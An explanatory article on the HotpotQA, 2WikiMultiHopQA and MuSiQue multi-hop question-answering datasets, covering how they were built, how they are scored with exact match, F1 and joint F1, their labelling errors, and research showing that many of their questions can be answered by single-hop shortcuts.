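# Multi-hop question-answering datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as tests of reasoning and as training data

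## What is a multi-hop question, and how are answers scored?

A multi-hop question takes two or more separate facts to answer, usually from different documents. Researchers use such questions to check whether a computer system can combine facts or can only look them up one at a time. Much of this work uses three datasets of questions based on Wikipedia: HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) and MuSiQue (2021). Researchers use them both to test and to train language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

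Take a question from MuSiQue: "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The question does not name the first president, so a reader has to work out who that was before looking for a successor. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, split it in two:

1. Who was the first President of Namibia? Sam Nujoma.
2. Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? Hifikepunye Pohamba.

This list is the question's decomposition. Each line is a hop, meaning one reasoning step, which usually involves finding one fact in one passage. Sam Nujoma is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that answers one hop and that the reader needs to pose the next. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term with a question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer, in which Thom Yorke is the bridge entity.

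MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs with every question. For the Namibia question, two of them are gold passages, which the dataset marks as needed for the answer. The other 18 are distractors, which are not needed. If one of the distractors reports who followed some other country's first president, a reader who skips the first hop finds two successors and has no way to choose between them. But if Pohamba is the only successor in the 20 paragraphs, the same reader can give the right answer without learning who Nujoma was. Any way of reaching the right answer that skips an intended hop is a shortcut.

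Some chains are longer. The MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three hops, from Billy Giles to Belfast, from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and from there to the pound sterling. Other multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. One example is "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", a comparison question of the kind that Yang and colleagues introduced. A reader needs two facts to answer it but can look them up in either order.

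The word "hop" is less precise than these examples suggest. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that it can mean a step between documents in one dataset and a step between sections of one document in another. Their definition requires at least two pieces of context that together establish the answer. The number of hops therefore depends on the available texts as well as on the question. A biography of Nujoma that calls him Namibia's first president and also names his successor would answer the Namibia question in one hop.

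Earlier datasets rarely required even two hops. The best known, SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), holds 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about single Wikipedia paragraphs. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018), Min, Zhong and colleagues examined 50 of these questions, drawn at random, and found that 92% of the answerable ones needed only a single sentence. WikiHop, introduced in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), did have questions that crossed documents. Yang and colleagues objected that datasets of this type were built from knowledge bases, whose fixed lists of relations limit what a question can ask, and that they gave systems the answer without the evidence for it. For HotpotQA, they had people write questions freely and marked the evidence sentences. Two years later,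 in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), Ho, Nguyen and colleagues argued that many HotpotQA questions need no multi-hop reasoning and that marked sentences do not fully explain how to get from question to answer. Their 2WikiMultiHopQA adds the chain of facts that links the two. Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by composing MuSiQue's questions from single-hop ones, so that each hop would need the answer to the one before it.

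### Three ways to pose the same question

An examiner can give a system the Namibia question with a fixed set of passages, a large corpus to search, or no text at all.

With fixed passages, the task is reading comprehension. HotpotQA's version, called the distractor setting, mixes two gold passages with eight distractors. 2WikiMultiHopQA also gives ten passages per question, and MuSiQue gives 20. The evidence is always among the passages, and the system has to pick it out and combine it.

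In the search setting, the system must find the evidence itself. In HotpotQA's "full wiki" setting, it searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. Finding evidence is harder for multi-hop questions. The Namibia question contains the words "President" and "Namibia" but not "Nujoma", so a search on its wording may well miss a paragraph that says who succeeded Nujoma. The system may have to search, read, and then search again.

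In closed-book answering, the system has only what it learned in training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared the search setting to an open-book exam and the closed-book setting to an exam for which the student has memorised everything beforehand. (The similar term "closed-domain", which Mavi and colleagues use, means the setting with fixed passages.) Closed-book scores are also a useful check on the other two settings, because a model that learned about Namibian politics in training can answer "Pohamba" without using any of the 20 paragraphs it is given.

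Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models to answer closed-book. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on examples of one task, here questions paired with answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule therefore shapes the model, so it matters which answers the usual rules score highly.

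### Exact match and F1

The two standard scores, exact match and F1, come from SQuAD. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA adopted both, while Trivedi and colleagues report only F1 for MuSiQue. Before comparing the system's answer with the reference answer, HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, lowercases both and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. Exact match is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

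F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the system's answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "President Barack Obama" and the system answers "Barack Obama". Both words of the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer has two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. If the two strings are swapped, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is still 0.8. Exact match is 0 in both cases, even though the answer is correct. If a question has several reference answers, the SQuAD rule takes the best score among them. Papers report the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

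F1 measures only word overlap, so it can also give a wrong answer a high score. One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA is "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A system that stops after the first hop will name the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter. That answer shares five of its six words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.83, higher than the score for the correct answer "Barack Obama". Exact match gives the wrong answer 0. HotpotQA's script gives no partial credit on yes/no questions, so if the reference is "yes", the answer "yes, both are" scores 0.

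People do not score 100 on these measures either. On SQuAD's test questions, human answers scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1 when compared with other people's answers. Most mismatches occurred because one person included an inessential phrase that another left out, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough".

Both scores suit systems that copy a short span out of a passage, as systems did in 2016, much better than they suit models that write their own sentences. Roberts and colleagues took a set of questions from web searches and checked by hand 150 closed-book answers that exact match had marked wrong. Only 62% were really wrong. In 20 cases the model had phrased the answer differently, in another 20 the reference list lacked a correct answer, and 17 questions made no sense without the date or the article they referred to. Extra words also lower F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario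 Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden" where the reference is "Sweden". The answer scores 0.40 if "the" counts as a word and would score 0.50 under HotpotQA's rules, which drop it. The same paper also tested one model on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations, and changed only the instructions on how to answer. Average F1 moved from 18.7 to 52.9. The effect should be smaller on HotpotQA, where the reference answers are short names and dates, but it does not disappear.

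Many evaluators therefore use a second language model as a judge, which reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on long documents with distractors, uses such a judge for its main score and reports exact match and F1 as reproducible secondary scores. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these judges. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) scores HotpotQA with a judging prompt whose designers had found 98% agreement with human markers. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports no judge scores because the judge it tried marked between 11% and 65% of refusals to answer as correct, depending on the system being tested. Marking the same 50 outputs 20 times also gave accuracies ranging from 0.30 to 0.38.

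These findings are compatible because a judge's accuracy depends on its model and its instructions. MUDDLE's instructions, for example, tell the judge to mark refusals as incorrect. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of score affects comparisons less than absolute levels. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse models do when a question reaches them over several turns of a conversation. The drop was nearly the same under F1 and under a judge (4.1 and 3.8 points on average in one set-up), and the two measurements had a correlation of 0.94 across configurations. F1 is still standard on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, according to *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a judge only for benchmarks with longer answers. An F1 gap between two models is worth taking seriously if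 they answered under the same instructions, but a gap between figures from different papers may only reflect how tersely each model was told to reply.

### Joint F1

A right answer does not show that a system found the right evidence. HotpotQA's authors therefore had their crowdworkers mark the supporting facts, the sentences that anyone would need to reach the answer, and they require systems to list those sentences too. The script scores the list by precision and recall, counting sentences where it previously counted words. Joint F1 then multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before combining them:

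joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The bridge entity is the singer Andrew Wood, the answer is Malfunkshun, and the evidence is five sentences from two paragraphs. Suppose a system answers "the band Malfunkshun" and lists four sentences, three of them correct. Scoring ignores the article "the", so one of the answer's two remaining words is right, which gives an answer precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. For the sentences, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. The answer and the evidence each have an F1 of 0.67. Joint precision is 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375, joint recall is 1 × 3/5 = 0.6, and joint F1 is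 0.46.

The multiplication makes the joint score much stricter than either of its parts. Yang and colleagues' baseline, a now outdated recurrent neural network, scored 59.0 on answer F1 and 66.6 on supporting-fact F1 with the ten fixed passages, but 41.4 on joint F1. It got both the answer and the full list of supporting sentences exactly right on 12% of the questions. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues also multiply in a precision and a recall for the chain of facts that the system gives as its reasoning. In the Earl of Exeter question, that chain has two links, from the 7th Earl to his father and from the father to the grandfather, so a system that picks the right sentences but gets a link wrong loses credit.

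## How were HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA built?

Both datasets take their passages from the openings of Wikipedia articles. People wrote HotpotQA's questions, while a program generated 2WikiMultiHopQA's from a database and sentence templates. This explains many of the differences between the two, including how the questions sound and what kinds of errors they contain.

### HotpotQA: people write about linked passages

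In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowdworkers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and asked for questions that needed all of them. This went badly because most sets of paragraphs have too little in common for a sensible multi-hop question. The team therefore used Wikipedia's links to find pairs of related passages. A link in the first paragraph of an article usually marks a real relation between two things. It also points to a specific article, which makes clear who is meant when several people share a name.

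The team took the first paragraph of every article in a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017 and recorded its links. They built a directed graph with an arrow from article *a* to article *b* if the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. The subject of *b* can usually serve as a bridge entity. For example, the paragraph on the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the paragraph on Hield gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. A worker who saw both paragraphs wrote "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?"

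Some links don't lead to good questions. Many articles link to a country without having much else in common with it, and workers found it hard to ask anything interesting about technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. The team therefore restricted the bridge entities to pages it had chosen. It drew up 591 categories of popular pages, sampled linked pairs from each, checked by hand whether a multi-hop question was possible, and kept the categories where one usually was.

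Three times out of four, the collection program showed a worker a linked pair of this kind. Otherwise it asked for a comparison question about two entries drawn at random from one of the team's 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth. Some comparison questions had to have a yes/no answer, because such questions can require both passages. For example, a reader needs both to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?", but can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the passage on Iron Maiden alone.

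After writing a question and its answer, workers marked the supporting facts. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned bonuses for the number of questions they wrote or for their speed, regardless of how many hops a question actually needed.

The eight distractors come from a search. For each question, the team used tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old method that matches texts by their words, to find eight similar paragraphs in Wikipedia. In its simplest form, tf-idf gives each word in a paragraph this weight:

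weight = (times the word occurs in the paragraph) × log(number of paragraphs ÷ number of paragraphs containing the word)

A paragraph's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the question. In a collection of five million paragraphs, a word that occurs in half of them has a log factor of 0.7, and a name that occurs in only 50 has a log factor of 11.5, so the ranking depends largely on rare names. The team used a version that also includes pairs of adjacent words.

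This method has a weakness when applied to multi-hop questions. The Hield question, like the Namibia question, does not name its bridge entity, so the search will probably return paragraphs about other tournaments and few biographies of professional players. A reader can then pick out Hield's biography by its type and skip the first hop.

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by the reasoning they call for:

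| Reasoning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bridge entity, then answer the second hop | 42% | The Hield question |
| Compare two entities | 27% | Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? |
| Find the entity that meets several conditions (intersection) | 15% | Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra"? |
| Infer a property through a bridge entity | 6% | What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in? |
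| Other reasoning with more than two supporting facts | 2% | |
| Answerable from one of the two passages | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

The 6% figure for questions answerable from one passage looks low. The passage on the baseball player Dave Parker gives his nickname, "The Cobra", so a reader who finds it has the answer to the Pirates question and needs the other passage only to confirm that Parker was a Pirate. Such a question counts as multi-hop in the sample because its wording contains two conditions, even though a reader may not need both to find the answer.

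### 2WikiMultiHopQA: templates filled from a database

Ho and colleagues started from Wikidata, a collaborative database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. One triple is (John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter; father; John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter). Wikidata entries connect to Wikipedia articles, so a program can pick a few triples, check that the article summaries mention the same facts, and drop the names into a ready-made question. The program produced four types of question:

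| Type | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | 45% | Why did the founder of Versus die? |
| Comparison | 57,989 | 30% | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | 21% | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? |
| Inference | 7,478 | 4% | Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? |

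Compositional and inference questions both require finding a bridge entity. A compositional question includes both relations in its wording (the founder, and how he died). An inference question uses a single relation that follows from the two, so the reader has to know, for example, that a paternal grandfather is a father's father. A bridge-comparison question has four gold passages, two for the films and two for their directors.

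For the comparison questions, the team took the 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data, used software to replace the names with labels such as "person", and based their templates on the results. They wrote the other templates by hand. The 799 compositional templates combine 13 first relations (such as director, mother and founder) with 22 second relations (such as date of birth, employer and place of burial). The 62 bridge-comparison templates cover only films and their directors or producers.

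The inference questions use 28 logical rules, which the team selected from the output of a rule-mining program and checked by hand. Some of the rules are only usually true. One is that the mother of a man's child is his wife, and another is that a person studied where their doctoral adviser works. Before using such a rule, the team checked its conclusion in Wikidata. It rejected the rule that a person born in a country has its nationality, even though this is nearly always true, because biographies tend to state nationality outright, which leaves nothing to infer.

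The Earl of Exeter question shows the whole process:

1. The program picks an entity at random, here the 7th Earl, and finds the triple (7th Earl; father; 6th Earl).
2. It does the same for the 6th Earl and finds (6th Earl; father; 5th Earl).
3. The two relations match the rule father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ paternal grandfather(a, c). This gives a new triple, (7th Earl; paternal grandfather; 5th Earl).
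4. The program fetches the Wikipedia summaries of the 7th and 6th Earls and checks what each one mentions.
5. It fills the template "Who is the #relation of #name?" with the relation and the 7th Earl's name. The reference answer is the 5th Earl, the supporting facts are the two sentences that name the fathers, and the two original triples become the chain of evidence.

In step 4, Ho and colleagues apply four conditions to every compositional and inference question. The passage on the 7th Earl must mention the 6th, and the passage on the 6th must mention the 5th, so that a reader can follow the chain. The passage on the 7th Earl must not mention the 5th, since the answer would then be available after one hop. The passage on the 6th Earl must not mention the 7th, since a reader could then search for the name in the question and go straight to the passage that contains the answer.

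The team also removed questions with several right answers. If Wikidata lists two directors for a film, the program discards questions that depend on identifying the director. A rule such as "the child of a child is a grandchild" can be used only for people with one listed child and one listed grandchild, which is why there are so few inference questions. For comparison questions, the team dropped pairs with equal values and balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

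The distractors in 2WikiMultiHopQA come from a tf-idf search, as in HotpotQA. From the 50 best matches, the program keeps only those that describe the same type of entity as the gold passages. A gold passage about a person therefore appears alongside other passages about people, which makes it harder to identify by type alone.

### Naturalness, variety and control

HotpotQA's workers could ask about anything in the two passages and word their questions freely. They asked about nicknames, band line-ups and the towns that merged into a Tokyo ward. In a sample of 100 answers, Yang and colleagues found 30 people, 13 groups, 10 places, 9 dates and only 6 that were "yes" or "no". The rest fell into smaller categories, including adjectives, artworks and common nouns.

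2WikiMultiHopQA's questions come from templates, such as "Which film whose director is younger, #name or #name?" In *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021), Fu, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to pick a question's relations from a list of 35 labels. It was right 99.9% of the time, and it identified the question type every time. Part of the difficulty of HotpotQA is understanding what its free-form questions ask, but a model can learn to do this almost perfectly in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Ho and colleagues counted 708 answer types in the dataset, but five of them cover 78% of the answers, and "yes" and "no" alone make up 31%.

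Templates let 2WikiMultiHopQA's designers enforce the conditions on the passages for every question and get the chain of evidence without extra work. HotpotQA's designers could only pick promising pairs of passages, ask workers for questions that needed both, and examine samples afterwards. But because 2WikiMultiHopQA relies on Wikidata, the database's gaps and errors end up in the questions.

### Errors in the text and the answers

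The program behind 2WikiMultiHopQA checks only whether a name appears in a passage, not whether the sentence containing it states the relation. For example, Wikidata records that Rakel Dink's spouse is Hrant Dink, but her Wikipedia summary contains his name only as part of the "Hrant Dink Foundation", which she heads. When Ho and colleagues examined 100 training questions, they found 8 whose text did not match the triple. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A mismatched question still has a reference answer, so a model that guesses from a nearby name gets credit, while one that reads the passages carefully and declines to answer does not.

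Even where the text supports the triple, the wording can differ. Fu and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of the director of the film *Top Floor Girl*. The reference answer is "French", but their system answered "French-born". HotpotQA's scoring rules delete hyphens, which turns that answer into "frenchborn" and gives it a score of 0 on both F1 and exact match. 2WikiMultiHopQA's maintainers later added lists of aliases and a new scoring script to deal with some of these mismatches.

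HotpotQA's mistakes more often come from ambiguity. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 of its questions to several leading models of the time and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They did the same for two other reading datasets, and in the three sets they found problems with up to 30% of the examples. Most of these were questions so open-ended that it is hard to list every acceptable answer. They treat their counts as lower bounds because the method misses questions where every model matched a bad reference answer.

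Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, report lower figures using a narrower definition, which counts only answers that differ in substance from the reference and are supported by the text. Several models with a search tool answered each question repeatedly, and a panel of other models judged whether the evidence supported each new answer. The paper reports valid alternatives for 11.1% of HotpotQA questions and 8.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Much of the gap between 11% and 30% is probably due to differences in phrasing, which exact match marks wrong even when a tolerant judge would accept them. The 8.6% is a little surprising, since Ho and colleagues had removed every ambiguous question they could find. But they used Wikidata to find them, so they would have missed a question about a film's director if Wikidata listed only one of its two directors.

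The official HotpotQA release also contains defects. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) reports 137 records with a blank sentence and 5 whose supporting facts point to a sentence that does not exist. Some answers are out of date. For example, Buddy Hield left the Sacramento Kings in 2022, so "Sacramento Kings" is correct only according to the 2017 passage.

### Human and baseline scores

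To measure human performance, Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowdworkers answer each of 1,000 questions. They scored the original question writer's answers against the new ones, which gave an F1 of 91.4 and an exact match of 83.6. Because question writers are unusually well informed about their own questions, these scores reflect agreement among workers more than how well a newcomer would do. F1 rises to 98.8 if one takes the best match among all the workers for each question.

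HotpotQA's 2018 baseline scored 69.0 on the same questions, ten points above its score on the whole test set, most likely because these questions had several reference answers it could match. Removing the distractors raised the score to 74.7. On the full development set, the baseline scored 58.3, and only 67.0 when given nothing but the supporting sentences. So a good part of the difficulty for a system of that generation was working out the answer once it had the evidence.

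For 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues had three graduate students answer 100 test questions. The students averaged 82.3 F1, and taking the best answer to each question gives an upper bound of 91.8. The team's baseline model, adapted from HotpotQA's, scored 58.5 on those 100 questions but only 43.9 on the full test set. Chance would not usually produce a gap that wide, so the sample was probably easier than the full test set, and the human scores may overstate how well people would do on it.

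The 2WikiMultiHopQA team ran HotpotQA's model on both datasets. It scored 58.5 on HotpotQA and 41.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and they concluded that their own questions were more difficult. The scores by question type make this hard to accept. Their baseline scored 62.6 on inference questions and 59.9 on compositional ones, but only 27.9 on comparisons and 20.5 on bridge-comparisons. Nearly all the comparison questions have two possible answers, so guessing at random would score about 50. A model that scores below chance has a fault of its own, so its low average is poor evidence that the questions are hard.

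Within a year, the order of question types by score had reversed. Fu and colleagues built a system that splits the question into relations, answers each part in turn and compares dates in a separate module. It scored 92.3 on bridge-comparisons and 73.2 on comparisons, against 68.3 on compositional questions and 66.4 on inference questions. By August 2023, a specialised system had reached an answer F1 of 90.9 on the test set, well above the students' average.

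### Sorting by difficulty, and what is left for training

Both teams wanted test questions that were hard for existing systems. They used very different filters to move the easy ones into the training data.

Yang and colleagues sorted the questions in two rounds. First they read 3 to 10 questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one passage, everything that worker had written went into a set called "train-easy". Sorting by worker is quick, but it misses single-hop questions from generally careful workers, and the sampling left out the less productive workers.

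In the second round they used three-fold cross-validation, training their baseline on two thirds of the remaining questions, having it answer the other third, and rotating the thirds until it had answered every question. The 60% it answered correctly and with high confidence became "train-medium". They divided the rest at random into a hard training set, a development set and two test sets, one for each setting. The baseline could read all the passages together, so a question in train-medium may well need two hops. By their own check, 93% of these questions are multi-hop.

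Ho and colleagues instead filtered the questions with a single-hop version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that could not reason across passages. They used five-fold cross-validation on the entire dataset, and the model's average F1 was 86.7. They put every question it solved into the training set.

| Subset | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training, easy | 18,089 | none |
| Training, medium | 56,814 | 154,878 |
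| Training, hard | 15,661 | 12,576 |
| Development | 7,405 | 12,576 |
| Test | 7,405 for each of two settings | 12,576 |
| Total | 112,779 | 192,606 |

A model that cannot combine passages solved 154,878 of the 167,454 training questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, or 92%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its method guarantees multi-hop reasoning.

Luck explains part of it. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up half of the dataset, and a guess between two options is right half the time, so blind guessing could solve up to a quarter of all questions. The rest must come from clues that the conditions on the passages do not cover. One of Fu and colleagues' examples asks for the birthplace of Kévin Ledanois's father, Yvon Ledanois. A reader can find the passage on Yvon by the surname, even if it doesn't mention Kévin. Family relations and shared surnames are both common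 in the templates. The model had also trained on four fifths of the data, with the same templates, and could learn which sort of passage usually holds the answer for each template.

The filter also affects the 2WikiMultiHopQA paper's evidence that its questions require multi-hop reasoning. The paper reports that a single-hop model scored 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA, and it attributes the 8.7-point difference to better construction. But the same kind of model had averaged 86.7 on the unfiltered questions, so the 55.9 almost certainly comes from the questions left after filtering, which a single-hop model had already failed to answer. HotpotQA's test questions had passed a different filter, which did not target single-hop models. The comparison supports the claim that 2WikiMultiHopQA's development and test sets are harder to solve in one hop. It is much weaker evidence that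 the construction method is better, and no evidence that the training set is harder.

Shortcuts matter more for training than for testing. If a shortcut gives the right answer to most of the examples, a model can do well by learning it. An outcome reward, which in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the final answer is right, is the same whether the model chained both hops or matched surnames by luck. A stronger model may still follow both hops because it finds that easy, but the training data does little to encourage this.

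Removing the easy questions from HotpotQA's training data does not clearly help. When Yang and colleagues trained their baseline without them, its F1 fell only slightly, from 56.2 to 55.1. When they also removed the medium questions, it fell to 43.6. That run used only 15,661 questions, so the drop may be due more to the smaller amount of data than to the difficulty of the questions, and a large pretrained model would probably lose less.

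Researchers often use the training split of 2WikiMultiHopQA without separating the two parts. For example, Zhang and colleagues took 15,000 questions from it as source material for reinforcement learning. If they chose at random, a single-hop model from 2020 had already solved about 13,900 of them.

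## Can the questions be answered without chaining the evidence?

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. It is meant to be answered from two passages. The one on the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, names the bonobo as the protected animal, and the one on the bonobo gives its older name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The other eight passages are distractors found by a tf-idf search, which mostly turned up pages containing the French for "nature reserve". They describe a plant reserve in northern France, a village with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and five parks and islets in the Caribbean. Only the bonobo passage is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name, without learning what the reserve protects.

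Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* to argue that whether a question is multi-hop depends on the passages supplied with it as well as its wording. Yang and colleagues had written that their procedure made multi-hop reasoning necessary. In 2019 and 2020, several groups tested that claim with the neural networks of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the questions have not changed, and researchers still use versions of the same tests.

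### Reading one passage at a time

If a model that cannot combine passages answers a question correctly, the question does not strictly need two passages. Min and colleagues built such a model from BERT. It takes the question and a single passage as input, and produces an answer and a score for how likely it is that the passage contains no answer. It processes each of the ten passages independently, then returns the answer from the passage with the lowest no-answer score.

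This model could not follow a chain of evidence, but it scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's development set. The best published system on the leaderboard in March 2019, which could follow a chain, scored 69.76 on the test set. HotpotQA's own baseline, which can read the passages together, scored about 58.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, split the text more finely. Their models compare the question with each sentence separately and pick the sentence most likely to contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen sentence contained the answer.

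| Dataset | Random sentence | Simple model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4 | 45.4 | 57.2 |
| WikiHop | 6.5 | 60.9 | 66.1 |
| SQuAD | 22.1 | 70.0 | 88.0 |

The models did better on SQuAD, as expected for questions about single paragraphs, but they also found the right sentence for more than half of the HotpotQA questions. One HotpotQA question asks where the hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence that places the Group's head office in Delhi shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, so a model can find it by matching words.

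Chen and Durrett point out that their test may overstate what a single-hop model can do, since the model only has to pick the sentence containing the answer, and that sentence can contain several plausible answers. But both of their models were small recurrent networks, and a pretrained model like BERT would probably have picked the right sentence more often.

They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with the right answer and nine entities drawn at random from the passages as options. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for one that also read the passages. Most of the random options are probably the wrong type of answer for the question, so a model can eliminate them without reading the passages. This shortcut is much less effective in HotpotQA's normal format, where the system has to find the answer in the text.

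People can skip hops too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. One group saw all ten passages and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw nine, without the gold passage that leads to the answer, and scored 82.06. Removing half of the intended evidence lowered the F1 score by only about five points, though some students may have already known an answer, which this test cannot distinguish from a shortcut.

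### Why one hop is often enough

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them from the supplied passages. They left out four whose reference answers were wrong or ambiguous.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* |
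| Redundant evidence | 26 | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures |
| Plain single-hop | 8 | The release date of an album by Poison |

The Hefferline question needs both hops because the distractors include other universities. In the Corliss Archer question, only one actress in the ten passages held a government post, so a reader can answer without using the film. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the clue about shipbuilding.

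With a sample of 100, the true share of bridge questions that need both hops could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%. Yang and colleagues put the share of questions answerable from one passage at 6%, which looked much better because they judged the questions by their wording.

The categories also matter for repairing the dataset. Better distractors could turn the 35 questions in the second row into real multi-hop questions, but they would not help with the 34 in the last two rows. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, give an example of a question that better distractors can't fix, which asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single sentence in the passage on *The Babadook* identifies it as her debut and names the producers.

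Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions they sampled, which they blame on final hops that are too specific. One question asks what the football statistics body IFFHS voted goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A model can find the right sentence by matching "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. A less specific phrase such as "What government position" gives a word-matching model fewer clues, and a single distractor about another official would be enough to block the shortcut.

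Matching by type needs very little of the question. Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting from the question word, which reduces the bonobo question to "What is the former name". Their single-passage model still scored 52.13 F1, about 15 points below its score on the full questions.

Comparison questions, which make up about a fifth of the development set, are harder to answer from one passage. Min and colleagues estimated that 45% of them always need both passages, such as a question asking whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The single-passage model scored 54.46 F1 on these, close to what guessing between two options would give. Another 36% may need both, depending on the facts. If a question asks whether two things are both magazines and the first is not, the answer is "no" and the second passage is unnecessary. The model scored 56.16 on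 these, and 70.54 on the 17% that can always be answered from one passage.

### Do harder distractors help?

Since weak distractors were the largest problem, Min and colleagues tried to choose stronger ones. For each question, they took the 50 best tf-idf matches, ran the single-passage model on each, and kept the eight passages it scored as most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these distractors had been in the original sets. They also tried a version that kept only passages about the same type of entity as the gold passages. They then retrained the model on the training questions with new distractors chosen in the same way.

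| Test distractors | F1, trained on original distractors | F1, trained on adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The first column shows a fall of 20 points or more, but most of it came from testing the model on distractors unlike those it had trained on. Retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss. The retrained model still reads one passage at a time, so it cannot have learned to chain and must have found other clues within single passages. Only about seven points of the fall reflect questions that had become harder for a single-hop reader.

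This is why a drop in score on new distractors is weak evidence that a dataset has been fixed. A stricter test is to train a single-hop model on the new version and check whether it still fails. The third row is relevant to 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also has distractors matched to the gold passages by type. In Min and colleagues' experiment, that filter made little difference once the model had been retrained.

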